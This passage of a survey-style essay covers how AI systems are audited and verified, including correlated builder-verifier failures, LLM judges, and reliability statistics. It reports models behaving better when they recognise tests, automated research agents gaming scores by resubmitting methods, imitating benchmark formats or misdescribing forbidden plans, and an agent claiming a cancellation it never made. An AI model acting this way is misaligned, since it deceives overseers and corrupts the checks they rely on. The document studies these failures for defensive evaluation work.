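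Once somebody has noticed a new kind of failure, developers can write a test for it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on a later system card, lists a section on the models' tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, from which programmers download code.

### Why planted results may not carry over

Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason to think that planted behaviours are easier to find than real ones. Narrow training to plant a behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal activity, while a fault that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. But their models were also trained not to confess, which makes the planted behaviours harder to find, and many models with real faults would not have had that training. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

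Test recognition is harder to allow for. A planted behaviour normally appears in tests, because researchers check that it does before they include the model. A model with a real fault may behave better when it recognises a test. The best detection rate in *AuditBench* is 58%. Suppose an auditor achieves that rate in audits where the behaviour can appear, but the target recognises half of all audits and behaves well throughout them. The auditor's detection rate across all audits is then 0.58 × 0.5 = 29%. No experiment on models that behave the same whether or not they are being tested would reveal this drop.

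Anthropic has tried to measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by suppressing the internal activity associated with that recognition. In Claude Opus 4.6, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour in automated audits, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other evaluations, according to the system card as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The audit of the unaltered model may therefore have been somewhat too favourable. However, suppressing internal activity could have side effects, so the size of the increase may not accurately reflect how the model behaves in use.

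Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on one such audit, the company's alignment assessment, to argue that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the card underestimates this problem and that most of the evaluating models come from the same family as the model they evaluate. The post argues that some conclusions are more confident than the methods allow, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

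### Letting AI systems repair what the tests measure

Once a test gives a score, an AI system can also try to improve that score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, describes agents that train other models to behave better. The full paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. It covers ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery of the user's beliefs and invented claims.

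For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

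(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

For example, a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5. The program combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.08 have an ordinary average of 0.36 but a geometric mean of 0.27, and a single score of zero makes the result zero.

The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one benchmark per failure from them entirely. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all the Petri audits. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

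For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's general abilities. But the researchers got one attempt and never saw a result. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which favours lucky scores. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison, and add that the participants may not represent the strongest people in the field. Chen and colleagues see the results as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents try many methods, and people refine the promising ones. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the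 researchers.

A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for cheating and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score better by chance. In the others, it had imitated a benchmark's format or misdescribed a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. As with any judge, the number of cases the monitor caught does not show how many it missed. Chen and colleagues also say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

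In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Because the agent was trying to raise the Petri score in this trial, the 65% is weaker evidence than the audits of the small models, where the search did not use Petri. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training.

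In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even if no agent cheats, automated research on tasks that are hard to judge may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned a model. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such tasks, since they chose failures for which benchmarks already existed.

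### Verifiers written by coding agents

Most tasks have no benchmark, so someone has to write the verifier first. A coding agent can do this, but nobody can test the verifier the way programmers normally test a program, because the attempts it will judge don't exist yet.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, built a harness for this job, meaning the software that gives a language model its tools and instructions. It adds three things to a standard coding agent:

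- a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, with the rule that the recorded state of the system outranks anything the agent under test says about it;
- a library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, banking and airline operations that task descriptions tend to leave out;
- nine short principles, such as checking outcomes instead of details that the task leaves open.

In the airline example, a model may write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. A verifier that follows the evidence rule compares the database before and after the claimed cancellation.

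Before accepting a new verifier, Veritas runs it on something known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state. If the verifier crashes or accepts the wrong example, the agent gets one chance to rewrite the verifier. This catches verifiers that are far too lenient. It can't catch ones that are too strict, because that would require a known correct solution, which the agent doesn't have.

To measure the finished verifiers, the researchers compared their verdicts with those of the benchmarks' official verifiers. These can be wrong as well. One audit found that 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified had tests that accepted wrong solutions. So the researchers tested the official verifiers first, using correct solutions and deliberately spoiled ones, such as a solution with one line missing or a result with one corrupted file. Depending on the benchmark, the checks included whether:

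1. the official verifier accepted the reference solution;
2. it accepted some attempts and rejected others;
3. removing one of its checks changed the verdict on some attempt, which shows that the attempts were varied enough to exercise that check;
4. a person had resolved every unexpected verdict;
5. three repeated runs gave the same result.

The table shows agreement as kappa, with a missing verdict counted as an error. The same language model, GLM-5.2, wrote all the verifiers.

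| Benchmark | Tasks | Best of seven other harnesses | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Customer service for airlines and banks | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Changes to existing software | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench | Work on a computer's command line | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science | Scientific work on the command line | 0.474 | 0.548 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but by modest margins. It scored 0.720 on SWE-bench Verified in one run and 0.741 in another, a difference almost as large as its lead on that benchmark. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's own harness did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where the two could be compared.

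The nine principles contributed most on the customer-service tasks. Without them, kappa fell from 0.787 to 0.250, below the 0.563 that the same coding agent scored with none of the three additions. The agent used the extra rules to write more checks, which rejected more correct work.

The main remaining fault of the verifiers from Veritas is also excessive strictness. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, while the official verifiers more often err by accepting wrong solutions. Requiring every attempt to pass both would let fewer mistakes through but would also reject more than half of the reference solutions.

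## When builder and verifier fail together

A verifier has to catch the mistakes made by the builder (whoever or whatever produced the work), just as a second verifier has to catch what the first one misses. A verifier with a good average record can still let many defects through if it tends to miss the kinds of mistakes the builder tends to make.

### How shared difficulty lets defects through

Suppose that a coding agent writes small programs for a car and a second language model reviews them. For a given task x, let b(x) be the probability that the agent's program has a defect, and t(x) the probability that the reviewer misses the defect if there is one. A defect escapes if both happen. With E for the average over all tasks, the escape rate is

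E[b · t] = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t).

The first term on the right is the product of the two average rates, and it would be the full result if the two systems failed independently. The second term, the covariance, is positive if the reviewer tends to be weak on the tasks where the agent is weak, and negative if the reviewer tends to be strong on those tasks.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee used a model of this kind in 1985 to explain why separately written programs fail together, and Ghanem applies it to a builder and a verifier. If some tasks are harder than others for both, the covariance is positive even when neither copies from the other.

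Suppose that 90% of the tasks are routine and 10% are hard:

| | Routine tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent introduces a defect (b) | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| Reviewer would miss a defect (t) | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Both happen (b · t) | 0.05% | 22.55% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the two averages gives an escape rate of 0.5%. The true rate is 2.3%, and nearly all the escaped defects are in the hard tasks. The covariance accounts for the difference of 1.8 percentage points.

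Ghanem defines the coincident-failure ratio as

ρ = escape rate / (defect rate × miss rate),

which is 2.3 / 0.5 = 4.6 here. A ratio of 1 means that the two systems fail independently, and a higher ratio means that they tend to fail together. One can also calculate it by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own defects by its miss rate on defects that somebody planted independently. In the example, 82% of the agent's defects are in hard tasks, so the reviewer misses 46% of them. It misses only 10% of defects planted evenly across all tasks. A developer who tested the reviewer only on those planted defects would expect it to catch nine defects in ten, when it actually catches little more than half.

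The ratio depends on where the planted defects are. If 82% of them were also in hard tasks, the reviewer would miss 46% of them too, and the ratio would be 1. Matching the difficulty this way gives a better forecast of how many defects will escape. If the ratio were still above 1, the two systems would probably have more in common than finding the same tasks hard.

Ghanem expects language models to fail together because they have what he calls a shared generative substrate. Two models may have learned from the same public code, descend from the same base model, or work with the same tools and prompts. He argues that a model reviewing code will treat the patterns it tends to write as normal. This is a hypothesis, and he reports no experiment of his own. The closest measurements so far come from research on programs that several people or models wrote to the same specification.

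### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The vote corrects a mistake only if most versions don't share it. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in an experiment Wheeler discusses when defending his compiler check. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile at an incoming threat. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

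*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification. The study used 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, with one attempt per combination. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 tests to enter the main trial, and 48 did. Of these, 27 made no errors on a million inputs. But on 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

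Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

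Changing the programming language did little to prevent the mistake. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs had failures, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. If two programs each failed independently on 419 of a million inputs, they would have at least one failure in common only about one time in six.

Ron and colleagues also tried all 17,296 ways of choosing three of the 48 programs and letting them vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. One program's 10,469 failures account for more than half of the single-program average. The other 47 averaged about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. The published totals suggest that about 18 programs shared those failures, and any two of them can outvote a correct third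 program.

Some of the other failures came from the specification, which didn't say which of two ways to measure a certain angle. They are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when a program treats nearly equal numbers as equal. A reviewer that read the specification the same way as the program's author would have no reason to object.

Two studies from July 2026 looked at larger collections of programs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five languages. They discarded solutions that failed basic tests, then checked whether the remaining solutions to each problem failed on the same inputs. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce. The figure was 72% on inputs chosen to test extreme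 or unusual cases, as one would expect if shared difficulty were part of the cause.

A single solution was fully correct 88% of the time, and a majority vote among five raised this to 91%. That is 44% of the improvement expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, this share fell to 24%. Single-model groups were still correct more often than mixed groups (94% versus 91%), perhaps because more of them came from stronger models. Mixing models therefore doesn't make up for starting with weaker ones. Changing the wording of the prompt barely affected how often solutions failed together.

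*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of programs, counting a pair as failing only when both programs failed. Similarly, a defect escapes only when the builder makes an error and the verifier misses it. The study compared programs from 14 language models with programs that people had submitted to a contest website before language models were widespread. The table shows how many times less often a pair failed than a single program.

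| Problem and average failure rate of a single program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle lengths of the 3n + 1 rule, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Whether one number divides a factorial, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Pairing a human program with an AI program gave the best result on both problems. In some groups of programs for the first problem, mixed pairs did even better than independence predicts, so each kind of program tended to work where the other failed. On the second problem, however, even mixed pairs could fall far short of independence. The researchers discarded the less reliable programs to reach such low average failure rates, so these figures depend on a small number of remaining faults. Almeida and colleagues advise caution with the most extreme values.

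All three studies compare builders with other builders. Their results apply fairly directly to a verifier that solves the task itself and compares the answers, because it is effectively a second builder. A verifier that reads a finished program has a different job. It might recognise the wrong circle as a mistake even if it would have made the same mistake when writing the program, or it might find the formula familiar and accept it. The experiments on programs make the second possibility plausible, but only tests of verifiers can show how often it happens.

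### Judges that make the same mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges of other language models. Nine judges decided whether answers to difficult exam questions were right, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers also gave all the models the same questions in multiple-choice form, which they could mark objectively. They used those results to measure how similar two models were, allowing for the fact that accurate models often agree because both are right.

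All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice questions (51% versus 41%). After the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity still correlated with the judge's score, with coefficients between 0.35 and 0.65.

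A judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer that it would also have given, which could explain this result without any favouritism. But Panickssery and colleagues, cited by Ghanem, found that language models also favour their own writing. The models recognised text they had generated and scored it more favourably than people did, and the bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. Using a different model as the judge would remove this self-preference, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest that the new judge may still favour models that resemble it.

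Goel and colleagues also found that models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cite a 2025 study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which similarly found that larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

Rao and Callison-Burch then tested whether a different kind of judge makes different mistakes. They compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models from different companies. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, whereas a language model can reason in words before it answers. The judges rated essays, conversations and other texts that people had already rated.

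The researchers took each decision model's 84 most confident errors and checked how the three language models had judged the same items. For Jev, 242 of the 252 verdicts (96%) repeated the wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, the share would have been about 50%, judging by how often the language models gave that answer on comparable items. For the Decider, the share was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. The shares changed little, to 95% and 80%, when the researchers used a more expensive model from each company.

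"Wrong" here means different from the human rating, which is often debatable. Several people had rated the items behind 72 of Jev's 84 errors, and they disagreed with one another on 62 of those items. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of vague instructions. Even so, a second judge that makes the same errors as the first won't catch those departures from human judgement.

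Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave language models 2,458 cases, each pairing one criterion with either a research report or the record of a coding agent's work, and asked whether the work met the criterion. Three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 91% and 95% on the reports and between 85% and 89% on the coding records. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding records.

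An overlap of 16% can still be far more than chance. Suppose two judges rule on the same 1,000 cases, and each makes 80 errors, 22 of which they share. At least one judge is wrong on 138 cases, so the overlap is 22/138, or 16%. Two independent judges would share only about six errors, an overlap of 4%. If Peng and colleagues measured overlap this way, chance alone would give roughly 4% for the reports and 7% for the coding records. The real judges would then share several times as many errors as independent judges of the same accuracy.

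In the same example, the second judge correctly judges 58 of the 80 cases that the first judge gets wrong, or about 72%, whereas an independent judge would get 92% of them right. A developer who expected independence would overestimate the benefit, but a second judge that catches 72% of the first judge's errors is still much better than none.

The two studies also looked at different errors. Rao and Callison-Burch's most striking figures concern the errors a decision model was most confident about. The share of these errors that the language models repeated was 46 percentage points above the expected level, compared with 9 to 34 points, depending on the set of texts, for all of Jev's errors on the graded criteria. Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria, had two groups of people label every case, and settled the disagreements. This should have left fewer errors caused by unclear instructions,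 the kind judges are especially likely to share.

The average overlap in errors across all three models can also be low even if two lenient models share many false passes. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as required, while Gemini and Claude more often overlooked missing steps. A false alarm and a false pass can't occur on the same case, so a strict judge and a lenient one will share few errors. The two pairs that include GPT-5.4 therefore lower the average.

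### Keeping only what passes

In the coding agent example, the verifier checks one program per task. Developers often generate many candidates and keep those that the verifier passes, which makes its mistakes matter much more. Suppose 1% of candidates are correct, and the verifier passes all of these and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 candidates, it passes 100 correct ones and 495 wrong ones, so only about 17% of those it passes are correct.

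Shared difficulty makes this worse, because the tasks with the fewest correct candidates are often the ones where the verifier is weakest. If the verifier passed 55% of the wrong candidates, as the reviewer in the earlier example does on hard tasks, it would pass 5,445 wrong candidates along with the 100 correct ones, and fewer than 2% of the passes would be correct.

Trying again until something passes can even make an impossible task look solved. If every candidate is wrong and each has a separate 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 50 candidates passes is

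1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The developer would then have a program that passed its check but came from an agent that can't do the task. Keeping a record of the failed attempts helps the developer interpret the pass.

When a developer trains a builder against a verifier, rewarding it whenever its work passes, the builder learns to produce more of whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong work that the verifier fails to catch. Suppose that training doubles the share of correct candidates from 1% to 2%, but also raises the share of wrong candidates that pass from 5% to 20%. Out of 10,000 candidates, 200 correct and 1,960 wrong ones now pass. The pass rate has risen from about 6% to 22%, which looks like rapid progress, but the share of passing candidates that are correct has fallen from 17% to 9%.

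These numbers are invented, and training doesn't have to turn out this way. If doing the task properly is easier to learn than exploiting the verifier's weaknesses, the share of passes that are correct can rise. But the pass rate would increase in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which one has happened. Peng and colleagues similarly warn that a judge's remaining errors matter more when its verdicts are used as rewards or to choose which data to keep, especially if the errors concern important criteria.

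Training can also make a measured coincident-failure ratio out of date. A verifier's errors might at first be unrelated to the builder's weaknesses. After enough training, the builder's remaining defects will tend to be the ones this verifier misses, because the builder earned no reward when the verifier caught a defect. A second verifier that is not used in training can reveal the problem, as the hidden benchmarks did for the automated alignment researchers. It stops being a fair test once developers use its scores to choose between builders, because they will then tend to favor builders whose defects it misses.

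### Finding a verifier with different weaknesses

The ideal verifier is strongest where the builder is weakest. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in 1989 to programs developed by different methods, and showed that such programs could in principle do better than independent ones. In the example with routine and hard tasks, suppose that a different reviewer misses 11% of defects in routine tasks but only 1% in hard ones. Its average miss rate is still 10%, but the escape rate becomes

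0.9 × 0.01 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.01 = 0.0014,

or 0.14%. That is about one sixteenth of the original 2.3%, although both reviewers would get the same score in a test with defects spread evenly across the tasks.

#### Models from other companies

Using another company's model as the verifier is easy and often helps. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, groups that mixed models achieved a much larger share of the possible improvement than groups from a single model. But the language models in Rao and Callison-Burch's study came from three companies and still repeated most of the same confident errors. Ghanem notes that companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models. IEEE 1012, a verification standard, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer, so two organisations can meet this definition while using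 the same model.

He therefore recommends measuring the coincident-failure ratio for each pair of builder and verifier, separately for each type of defect, and again whenever either model changes. Somebody has to find the builder's defects without relying on the verifier under test, because otherwise the count will leave out the defects that the verifier misses. If the builder makes one serious mistake in 1,000 programs, checking 10,000 programs yields about ten defects, too few for a precise ratio.

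Asking the same judge several times is a weaker remedy. Peng and colleagues found that taking the majority of repeated verdicts improved accuracy, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes, because voting removes random variation but can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Combining different judges may not help much either. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, no panel of judges was significantly more accurate than its best member.

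They also tried letting a decision model handle the cases it was confident about and passing the rest to a language model. This often saved money, but with the cheaper language models it improved accuracy over the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight. The arrangement can beat the language model only when the decision model keeps cases that it gets right and the language model would have got wrong, and there were few such cases for Jev.

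#### Tools that don't learn

Conventional tools have limited coverage but are independent of AI models. A memory-error checker, for example, applies the same rules to insecure code whether or not the code follows a familiar pattern.

The circle mistake shows how a simple tool can avoid a weakness that many models share. When a program reports that three points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6, a separate search tool can look for a circle of that radius that contains them. In the earlier example, the circle centred at (5, 0) contains all three points. Anyone can confirm this by measuring three distances, so the circle is a certificate that the program was wrong.

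The tool would not have resolved the ambiguous angle, because its author would also have had to interpret the specification and might have chosen the same wrong reading. Being independent of the model's training data does not protect a verifier from an error in the instructions that it and the builder both follow.

#### People who judge first

People learn differently from language models, so they may make different mistakes. Almeida and colleagues' mixed pairs offer some support for this, although they compared people and models as programmers, not as reviewers. People also share mistakes with one another, as Knight and Leveson's students did, so adding human reviewers has limits too.

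The way a review is organised can also make a human reviewer less independent. A reviewer who first reads a convincing explanation of why a program is correct may look less carefully for defects or adopt the AI system's interpretation of the task. Ghanem cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

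Ghanem's remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI system's verdict or the builder's explanation. He bases this partly on research by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people relied less on a machine's answer when they had to form their own view first. More specifically, he predicts that seeing the verdict first raises the coincident-failure ratio between a human reviewer and an AI builder. Nobody has tested this directly, and he says that finding no measurable difference between the two orders would refute the prediction.

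Judging first takes longer than confirming a verdict, and reviewers can't do it for thousands of programs a day. Ghanem expects people who must approve every item at high volume to catch fewer defects than people who carefully check a sample, but this prediction also needs testing. He also recommends slipping known defects into the reviewers' work to keep them attentive and to measure how many they catch.

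## How much confidence a passed check adds

Developers who know how often a verifier misses defects can calculate what a pass is worth. They also need its false-alarm rate and an estimate, made before the check, of how likely a defect is. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 versions of a component have a certain defect, and that the verifier misses 10% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others:

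| | Pass | Flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective versions | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Correct versions | 760 | 40 | 800 |

Of the 780 versions that pass, 20 are defective, so a pass cuts the chance of a defect from 20% to 2.6%. The general formula, Bayes' rule, is

P(defect | pass) = P · m / (P · m + (1 − P) · (1 − f)),

where P is the chance of a defect before the check, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate.

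The miss rate has to be measured on defects like those the reviewer will face in use. The reviewer in the coding agent example missed 10% of the defects planted evenly across tasks, but 46% of the agent's own. At 46%, 92 defective versions pass along with the 760 correct ones, so a version that passes still has a 10.8% chance of being defective. A developer who relied on the 10% figure would underestimate this risk by a factor of about four.

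The starting estimate matters too:

| Chance of a defect before the check | After a pass, if the verifier misses 10% | After a pass, if it misses 46% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 32.6% |

Developers might base that estimate on their record with earlier components, but a short record supports only a modest claim. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its uses. For someone who began with no opinion about the method, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. They consider even that optimistic, because the next product may differ from the earlier ones in some important way.

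### What more verifiers add

If three verifiers each miss 10% of defects independently, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. Now suppose 2% of defects are invisible to all three, perhaps because their shared specification omits something. Each verifier still misses 10% overall, and their other misses and false alarms are independent.

| Verifiers that all pass the component | Defects they all miss, if independent | Defects they all miss, if 2% are invisible | Chance of a defect after the passes, if 2% are invisible |
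|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 0.73% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.60% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 0.64% |

The second verifier helps a good deal, but the joint miss rate can never fall below 2%. Going from three verifiers to five slightly reduces the confidence a pass justifies. Nearly all the defects that get past three verifiers are ones that no verifier can detect, so the extra two always pass them but mistakenly reject some correct versions.

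A less accurate verifier with different blind spots would reduce the joint miss rate more. If the third verifier missed half of all defects, independently of the other two, it would catch half of the defects they cannot detect, and the joint miss rate would fall to 1.3% instead of 2.1%.

### Measuring the miss rate

How much an experiment with seeded defects establishes depends on how many there are. A verifier that misses 1% of defects would catch 300 in a row with a probability of

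0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

If an AI verifier catches all 300 defects in a test, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. When it misses none, the upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of defects, so a test with 30 defects supports a limit of 10%, and one with 3,000 supports a limit of 0.1%. If it misses one, the test needs about 470 defects to support the 1% limit.

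The claim covers only defects like the planted ones. If 2% of the defects that occur in practice were invisible to the verifier, 300 drawn at random would almost certainly include some invisible ones. But developers plant the defects they think of, which may not include any that the verifier can't see.

The builder's own defects make a better sample, but they may be scarce. If there are only ten and the verifier catches them all, its miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

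### Why testing alone cannot support the strongest claims

Developers could instead run the component itself under realistic conditions and count its failures. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that λ is below one in a billion, they need a test long enough that a component with exactly that rate would pass it only 5% of the time:

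e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3/λ = 3 billion hours.

That is about 340,000 years for one machine, or 340 years for a thousand.

The one-in-a-billion target comes from civil aviation, where it applies to catastrophic failures. It isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

They reach a similar conclusion with Bayes' rule. For someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

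t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Establishing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million must be nearly convinced before testing that the program will run that long.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered whether finding and fixing bugs would achieve the required reliability sooner. For six programs from an earlier experiment, they extrapolated the trend in failure rate as programmers removed bugs. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Later bugs are harder to find because they cause failures less often. In some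 large systems that Littlewood and Strigini mention, about a third of the faults caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so developers need a new period without failures before they can trust the changed program. The same applies to retraining a neural network, which may change its behaviour on inputs it used to handle correctly.

Testing can't establish that rare failures are independent either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing will most likely show no coincident failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions fail independently would calculate a coincident failure rate of 3 in 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

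More modest claims are feasible to test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the US rate of fatal car accidents at a little over ten per billion miles. By the rule of thumb, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it is no worse, and a large fleet can cover that distance. Bloomfield and Rushby also think the public may expect driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which would raise the requirement to between 30 billion and 300 billion miles.

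### Replacing real hours with simulated ones

Simulation makes the number of hours much less of an obstacle. Butler and Finelli assumed that engineers could seldom afford to test more than ten copies of a system at once, but a data centre can run thousands of simulated cars. Feng and colleagues' learned traffic also cut the number of runs needed to estimate one crash rate by a factor of about 2,100. A similar reduction here would bring 3 billion hours down to about 1.4 million.

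But the evidence then rests on the assumption that the simulator is accurate. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious way to account for such assumptions, which is to suppose that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. Applied to a simulator, this gives

P(failure on the road) ≤ P(failure in an accurate simulation) + P(the simulator is wrong in a way that matters).

If the car doesn't crash in simulation, engineers can make their estimate of the first term very small by running more simulations. To estimate the second, they have to compare the simulator with the real world. If they do this for 10,000 hours of driving and find no important difference, the second term could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 per hour, 300,000 times the target. Most differences would probably not hide a crash, so the true risk may be far lower, but showing that takes further evidence. Without it,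 they would need to check the simulator against 3 billion hours of real driving, the same amount they hoped to avoid by using it.

Using AI to build the simulator doesn't remove this problem. A learned model of traffic is another AI component, and it may leave out the same rare events that were missing from the car's training data.

The tests also need an oracle, a way to decide whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli point out that this can take longer than producing the answer. An AI judge may be fast enough, and missing a random 10% of failures does little harm, because testing for about 11% longer makes up for it. But if the judge never recognises a certain kind of failure, extra tests won't reveal it. Even at one false alarm per million hours, 3 billion hours of testing would produce 3,000 for somebody to investigate.

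### Adding a guard that may be perfect

Engineers can sometimes make a stronger claim about two components together than testing supports for either one alone. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops this argument from the case of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where two systems can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software and must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it may have no design faults.

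For a car, let A be a learned braking system and B a small guard that brakes when the gap ahead becomes too short. A demand is a situation in which the car has to brake. Write p_A for the probability that A fails on a random demand. B is perfect if it never fails on any demand, however long it is in use, and p_B is the probability that it is not perfect. There are four cases:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
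|---|---|---|
| A brakes | Safe | Safe |
| A fails | Safe | Assume that B fails too |

Only the bottom right case can lead to a crash. Its probability is

P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).

B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and is the same on every demand. Once p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't make it any more or less likely that A fails on this particular demand. The first factor is therefore p_A, and

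P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

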